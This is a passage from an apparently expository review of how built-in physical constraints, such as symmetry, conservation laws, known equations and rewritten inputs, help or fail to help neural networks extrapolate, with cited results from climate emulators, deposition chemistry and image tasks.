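A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss. Physics-informed neural networks, the best-known example, add a penalty for violating a known equation at a chosen set of points. These points need no labels, so a developer can place some where there are no data. But the penalty acts only at those points, so they need to cover the region where the equation should hold. For example, if a law requires a slope of 1 everywhere and the penalty checks the slope only at whole numbers, the function x + sin²(πx) incurs no penalty but is wrong by 1 at x = 0.5.

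Training may also fail to satisfy the penalty. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes how gradients from the data and the physics can cancel and stall training, and how small violations can accumulate over a long simulation. *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) gives an example with a network that predicts the flow around an aircraft wing section. Air touching the surface should have zero velocity. With a soft penalty for this, the network placed the stagnation point, where the oncoming air comes to rest, upstream of the wing's front edge, and training became unstable. Stricter enforcement reduced the false velocity by up to a factor of 100 along most of the surface. The paper calls this a hard constraint, although the velocity was still not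 exactly zero.

### Symmetry built into the architecture

A model is *equivariant* under a transformation such as a rotation if transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way:

f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x and every transformation g.

If the output should not change at all, as when a network names the object in a rotated picture, the property is called invariance.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, applied this idea to models that predict how a scene will change after an action. The training scenes covered only a 90-degree range of orientations. If the model is equivariant and the real motion has the same symmetry, rotating a scene rotates both the prediction and the correct answer. Rotation doesn't change the distance between them, so the error is exactly the same at every orientation.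 The proof does not depend on the weights, so the result holds before, during and after training.

An ordinary network trained on the same range without augmentation had an error 12.7 times as large at its worst unseen orientation as at the familiar ones in a two-dimensional task, and 17.2 times as large in a three-dimensional one. These are medians over five training runs. The equivariant model's ratio was 1.00, which the theorem guarantees, so Wang treats it as a check that the code is correct. The failure of the ordinary network, which had several times as many parameters, is more informative.

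An error that is constant across orientations can still be large. In the three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's squared error was about 0.43 times that of a model that always predicts no change. The symmetry made the model equally accurate at every orientation but did not raise that moderate accuracy, and the ordinary network fitted the familiar orientations at least as well.

### Symmetry learned from data

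Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks without built-in symmetry can learn it from examples. They rotated MNIST digits to eight angles and trained networks on nine of the digits at all eight angles and the tenth at every angle except upright. A network that had learned rotation in general from the nine complete digits should recognise the tenth when it is upright. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all did much worse on these upright images than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

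Using more angles did help, which Perin and Deny explain with the kernel theory of very wide networks. A network classifies the missing pose correctly if the training examples most similar to it, as measured by the kernel, are mostly the same digit at slightly different angles. With eight angles, the nearest views of the same digit are 45 degrees away, and a different digit may be closer. When the network succeeds, it is interpolating between nearby examples rather than applying a symmetry it learned from the other digits.

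Augmentation closes these gaps by including every digit at every angle. When Wang trained the ordinary network on rotated examples from the whole range, the ratio of its worst error to its error on familiar inputs fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, which is close enough to 1 for many purposes. But the network may still give different outputs for rotated copies of an unfamiliar input, as Azulay and Weiss found with shifted images.

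Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that this defect can be removed by averaging the outputs of an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random weights. If every network trains on all the transformed copies of the data, the average is equivariant at every stage of training and for every input, however far from the training data.

In the a = b example, swapping a and b leaves the data unchanged, so augmenting with swapped copies adds nothing, and each model keeps the difference between its starting slopes. One model may end at (1.8, 1.2) and another at (1.2, 1.8). If the starting slopes are equally likely to favour a or b, averaging cancels the random differences left from initialisation and gives (1.5, 1.5), which is symmetric although neither model is. The averaged slopes are correct if the true rule is symmetric, but wrong if it is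 y = 2a + b.

The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, an average over infinitely many of them, and a finite set of transformations that the augmentation covers completely. For continuous rotations, Gerken and Kessel show that the remaining asymmetry is at most proportional to the spacing between the rotations used. In one of their experiments with real ensembles, networks learned the energy of a magnet model on a 5 by 5 grid, which stays the same when the grid turns by 90 degrees. On random inputs far outside the training range, single networks' predictions varied between rotations by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for large ensembles of wide networks.

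In another experiment, convolutional networks were trained on pictures of clothing, each rotated to 16 angles, and then classified handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave the same answer at 12.8 of the 16 angles, and an ensemble of 100 did so at 15.2. A network with built-in rotation symmetry scored 15.1 rather than 16 because rotating a grid of pixels by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees slightly alters the picture. Since none of these networks had a class for digits, the experiment measured only their consistency.

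*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removed the assumption of infinite width and extended the proof to continuous rotations and random augmentation. The proof still concerns the average over all possible training runs. It requires starting weights whose distribution has the symmetry, and an architecture that does not favour one orientation, which rules out a convolutional network with lopsided filters.

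Some data contain a symmetry without any augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained networks to add fine detail to coarse pictures of turbulent flow in a channel. The networks' responses became closer to equivariant as the number of examples grew, and more so for flow in the middle of the channel than near the walls. This agrees with the coverage explanation, since a wall gives the nearby flow preferred directions.

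### When symmetry removes useful information

An ordinary test may not show the benefit of building a symmetry into a model. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, trained a classifier to tell original examples from randomly rotated copies. If the data had no preferred orientation, the classifier could do no better than 50% accuracy. In standard collections of molecules, materials and three-dimensional shapes, it could often tell the originals from the copies, so the examples had strongly preferred orientations. A held-out test set has the same preferred orientations, so a model's score on it depends little on how well the model handles other orientations.

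Orientation can also help predict the label. A rotated 6 looks like a 9, so a network that ignores rotation loses the easiest way to tell them apart. Lawrence and colleagues prove that a similar loss can occur in linear regression even when the true rule is symmetric. If a feature that depends on orientation is strongly correlated with the feature that determines the output, an ordinary model can use both, but a symmetric model must discard the orientation-dependent one. When there are more input dimensions than examples, discarding it can raise the error on data like the training data. When there are fewer, augmentation always helped in their analysis. In their experiments on real datasets, symmetric methods improved accuracy on some but not others.

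### Conservation of energy in a small emulator

A conservation law restricts the output in a different way, by fixing a total. In fluids, currents and eddies exchange energy with each other, but the exchange itself neither creates nor destroys any. Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, built this into an emulator that computes each new state as

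x_{t+1} = F + M Q(x_t) x_t + noise.

Here F is a constant forcing, M is a fixed matrix, and Q is a rotation matrix that a neural network computes from the current state. Energy is half the squared length of x, which a rotation does not change, so the network can move energy between variables, but only F, M and the noise can add it.

Falasca and Zanna compared this emulator with an unconstrained one on a six-variable model of the large-scale atmosphere. Both trained on the same ten million steps and reached similarly small training errors, and both ran stably and reproduced the long-run distribution of every variable. But when the variables were given small pushes, the unconstrained emulator became unstable, while the constrained one reproduced the responses well. The constrained emulator also handled a steady force as large as one standard deviation of the variable it acted on, which moved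 the whole system to a new equilibrium.

On a more turbulent system with 20 variables, the unconstrained network needed about ten times as many passes through the data to reach the same training error.

Falasca and Zanna also tried a soft constraint derived from the data. They estimated which variables directly affect which others, then added a penalty of λ(∂f_k/∂x_j)² for each pair with no estimated direct link. For the six-variable system, they recovered every link, and the penalty improved the predicted responses. For the 20-variable system, they missed two real links and included a false one. They therefore capped the penalty so that the model could still learn a missed link from the data.

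The estimates come from the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates a system's response to a small push to its natural fluctuations. In its simplest, Gaussian form the response after t steps is

R_t = C_t C⁻¹,

where C is the covariance matrix of the states and C_t is their covariance with the states t steps later. This needs no perturbation experiment, so researchers can use it to check emulators of the real climate. But inverting C divides by its eigenvalues, so errors in C_t grow along low-variance directions just as label noise does in regression. Along an unseen direction, the inverse does not exist. The check is therefore least reliable for the perturbations that most need checking.

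Falasca and Zanna applied the method to the tropical climate, where the record is short and the constraint is only an approximation because many variables are missing. Their emulator captured the general pattern of El Niño's estimated responses. Adding a memory of past states brought the sizes of the emulator's responses much closer to the estimates.

### What a conserved total leaves open

In the six-variable emulator, the rotation preserves the length of a vector but does not constrain its direction, which accounts for five of the six degrees of freedom. The network therefore cannot create energy, but it must still learn how to distribute energy among the six variables.

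A conservation constraint leaves more of the output undetermined in larger models. If a network distributes heat among 30 atmospheric layers, fixing the total removes one degree of freedom and leaves 29. The network could put all the heat in the wrong layer and still conserve it exactly. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) cite networks that replaced the small-scale processes in a climate model. These networks made large errors in a climate 4 K warmer than the one they trained on, even after their developers made them obey conservation laws to machine precision. The energy constraint in Clark and colleagues' emulators also made little difference compared with the new training data.

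Restricting a model's form can leave the same kind of gap. Dong and Cheng's spectral filter, for example, had one for waves outside the band it was trained on.

### A known law for one variable

The clearest test of built-in physical constraints comes from spatial atomic layer deposition, a manufacturing process in which a surface moves under a narrow zone of reactive gas and picks up a thin layer of molecules. A curtain of inert gas separates this zone from the next. The aim is to predict how much of the surface the molecules cover from the speeds of the surface and the curtain gas.

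Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Chemistry-Informed Neural Network (PCINN) for Real-Time Spatial-ALD Coverage Prediction*, divided the problem according to what they knew. The gas flow is hard to describe with a formula, so a small network predicts a single number from the two speeds, the effective gas concentration c at the surface. The chemistry is known, so a fixed equation computes the covered fraction θ from that concentration:

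Γv dθ/dx = k₁c(1 − θ) − k₂Γθ.

Here v is the speed of the surface, x is the distance travelled and Γ is the density of places where a molecule can attach. Training adjusts the constants k₁ and k₂, which set how fast molecules attach and detach. Speed matters mainly because it determines how long the surface spends under the gas. The surface crosses the 5-millimetre zone in 10 milliseconds at 0.5 metres per second and in 2.5 milliseconds at 2 metres per second, and the equation accounts for the crossing time at any speed.

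Hu and colleagues then trained the hybrid model and a plain network on low speeds and tested them on higher ones. They repeated each test with eight random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the noise in the labels. A model that always predicted the average of the test values would have an R² of 0.

| Variable extrapolated | Training range (m/s) | Test range (m/s) | R², hybrid model | R², plain network |
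|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface speed (main effect built in) | 0.05–0.5 | 0.8–2 | 0.90 ± 0.13 | −0.16 ± 1.01 |
| Curtain speed (effect learned) | 0.5–2 | 4–16 | −7.9 ± 5.1 | −7.8 ± 3.3 |

Along the surface speed, the hybrid model's worst score was 0.61, while the plain network's scores ranged from −2.01 to 0.95. Along the curtain speed, both models had squared errors almost nine times the variance of the true values. The hybrid model therefore extrapolated well along the surface speed, whose effect Hu and colleagues had built in, but failed along the curtain speed.

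The training loss also included a soft constraint that penalised the model for predicting a higher gas concentration when the curtain was faster. This constraint has the correct direction, but it does not determine the size of the effect at speeds outside the training range.

With 30 training examples spread over the full range, the hybrid model scored 0.997 and the plain network 0.990, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown the difference between them. With only six examples, the hybrid model scored 0.915 and the plain network 0.78.

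Training also could not determine k₁ and c separately, because only their product affects the amount of gas that attaches. Doubling k₁ and halving c gives the same coverage. When Hu and colleagues started k₁ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it ended at 0.010, 0.038 and 0.059, although the true value was 0.01. The final value depended on the starting value, as the slopes do in the a = b example. This does not harm predictions of coverage, but a chemist could not take k₁ from the trained model.

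The test favours the hybrid model in one respect, because the simulator that generated all the data used the same chemical equation as the model. The built-in law was therefore exactly right. In a real factory it would be an approximation.

### A fixed pathway for carbon dioxide

ReRoute, the method of Yao and colleagues, applies the same division to an emulator that has already been trained. It needs no simulations in which carbon dioxide varies independently of the ocean. The emulator G normally receives the state of the atmosphere x, the carbon dioxide concentration s and other conditions z, such as ocean temperature. ReRoute replaces the prediction G(x, s, z) with

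G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s).

The network now always receives the same reference carbon dioxide concentration, s₀. The actual concentration, s, enters only through Γ, a fixed calculation of how changing the concentration from s₀ to s immediately affects the atmosphere. Yao and colleagues then train the network a little further on the original data, so that it learns to predict everything else from the remaining inputs.

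In the a = b example, this means knowing that b contributes exactly b to the output. Subtracting b from every label leaves 2a, so the network learns the correct slope for a even though a and b are always equal in the training data.

Yao and colleagues took the emulator that Clark and colleagues had trained without random carbon dioxide and compared it with a rerouted copy. The errors below are averages over the individually scaled output variables.

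| Test | Original emulator | With ReRoute | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, 2012 to 2020 | 0.0359 | 0.0327 | 9% lower |
| Ocean as in history, carbon dioxide fixed, 1979 to 2020 | 0.0311 | 0.0330 | 6% higher |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled | – | – | 18.2% lower |
| Random carbon dioxide | 0.1135 | 0.0775 | 31.8% lower |

ReRoute helped most where carbon dioxide and ocean temperature were furthest from their usual relationship, but its error with random carbon dioxide was still more than twice its error for recent history.

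Rerouting worked better on a simpler system, in which a substance drifts at speed c and spreads at rate D. In training, c and D had a correlation of 0.989. After 100 steps with unfamiliar combinations of the two, a Fourier neural operator had an average error of 0.0784. Rerouting D reduced this to 0.0130, and rerouting both variables reduced it to 0.0082. But here Γ was the exact solution of the equation, so the network had very little left to learn about either variable.

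ReRoute can also adapt ACE2-ERA5, an emulator of the real atmosphere. With carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level, the original emulator loses much of the surface warming that the ocean should cause, while the rerouted version keeps most of it. This follows largely from the design, because the network no longer receives the true concentration and so cannot use it as a shortcut. There is no correct answer to compare with, because nobody can run controlled experiments on the real atmosphere. The number of tropical cyclones also improved, falling from 49.8 to 43.6 a year, closer to the 40.3 in ERA5.

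Yao and colleagues prove that the method can recover the true response if two main conditions hold. First, all of carbon dioxide's direct effect must pass through Γ. Second, the historical data must still cover the kind of heating that carbon dioxide produces, with enough variation to determine how the atmosphere responds to it. The data need not separate carbon dioxide from ocean temperature.

### Inputs that change little in a warmer climate

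A developer can also redefine the inputs so that their values in unfamiliar conditions stay close to those in the training data. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree it warms. If the air warms by 8 K and its relative humidity stays at 80%, the amount of vapour rises by about 70%. A network that receives the amount of vapour may then have to extrapolate, but if it receives relative humidity instead, its input is unchanged.

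Beucler and colleagues made three such changes to networks that predict the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes. They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air. They also divided the heat carried by evaporation by a measure of how far the air near the surface is from saturation. They trained the networks on a simulated planet covered by water, then tested them on the same planet with a surface 8 K warmer and on a planet with continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴.

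| Model | Same cold climate | 8 K warmer | Cold, with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rewritten inputs and regularisation | 198 | 483 | 224 |

With the original inputs, the network was the better of the two models in the cold climate but much the worse in the warm climate. Rewriting the inputs cut its error in the warm climate by about four fifths, bringing it close to the error of 362 for a network trained on that climate.

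The rewritten inputs were less successful when the surface changed. Evaporation from land depends on how much water the soil and plants contain, so the third change works less well over land. The network needed regularisation to do better than linear regression on the planet with continents. This consisted of dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, and a normalisation layer. In the opposite direction, from continents to a water-covered planet, rewriting the inputs raised the error from 247 to 312.

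Choosing the inputs also required some evidence from another climate. Beucler and colleagues selected the three changes by testing how well networks trained in the cold climate predicted a climate 4 K warmer. An emulator of the real atmosphere can't be tested on the future climate in this way, so the choice would have to rest on physical reasoning or simulations.

### Why formulas can extrapolate better than networks

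A physical law written as a formula determines the output for every input. The equations of fluid motion describe both smooth and turbulent flow, whereas a network trained only on smooth flow usually fails on turbulence. The workshop paper *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) attributes this difference to the variety of a model's building blocks.

Dakhmouche and Gorji classify functions by the differential equations they satisfy. The exponential function satisfies y′ = y, and the sine satisfies y″ = −y. An equation that involves only the first derivative cannot produce an oscillation like the sine's, so a model whose parts all satisfy such equations cannot continue such an oscillation. They prove that the output of a single-input network of tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast outside the training range. The speed depends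 on the trained weights, so the output may not level off immediately.

One model summed several small networks of different depths to add variety. The average squared error outside the training range fell from 1.17 to 0.08 for a sine and from 0.22 to 0.15 for a quadratic. It rose from 0.002 to 0.008 for a tanh function, which matches the ordinary network's units. On records of electricity use, the error fell by about a quarter over the shortest period tested but by only 1% over the longest.

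Dakhmouche and Gorji's main theorem states that if a model's building blocks lack variety, some function fits the training data closely but is far from anything the model can represent. The same is true of a formula with a fixed list of terms. Formulas extrapolate better only when the true rule has a simple formula of the right kind, which Dakhmouche and Gorji assume. Many laws of physics have such a formula, but the difference between a cat and a dog may not.

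Training a network with a known equation as a penalty does not make it behave like the equation itself. Wei and colleagues tested such networks at phase transitions, and the networks still missed the structure of the unseen phase.

### Constraints that are wrong

A false constraint is easy to detect if it concerns a direction in which the data vary. In the a = b example, requiring p + q = 2 makes it impossible to fit the training data. But if a developer using ReRoute believes that b contributes 0.5b instead of b, the network learns 2.5a for the rest. The complete model, 2.5a + 0.5b, is correct on every training and held-out example but gives half the correct response when b changes alone. One accurate measurement at a = 0 and b = 1 would reveal the mistake, but a developer who could make that measurement would need the constraint less.

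Yao and colleagues therefore describe the need for nearly exact knowledge of the pathway as a limitation of their method. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) found that two other ways of combining physics with networks similarly depend on the problem meeting their assumptions, for example that separate effects add up. When it did not, networks trained to match only the known average effect of one input generally predicted better on unfamiliar data than those two methods.

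Researchers may be trying to find out whether the constraint holds. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out that a model that perfectly enforces a symmetry cannot discover physics that violates it.

A built-in constraint can improve generalisation even when it holds only approximately. Wang made the simulated world less symmetric while keeping the symmetry in the model. The model's error at unseen orientations rose, but stayed below the unconstrained network's even when the symmetry was more than half broken.
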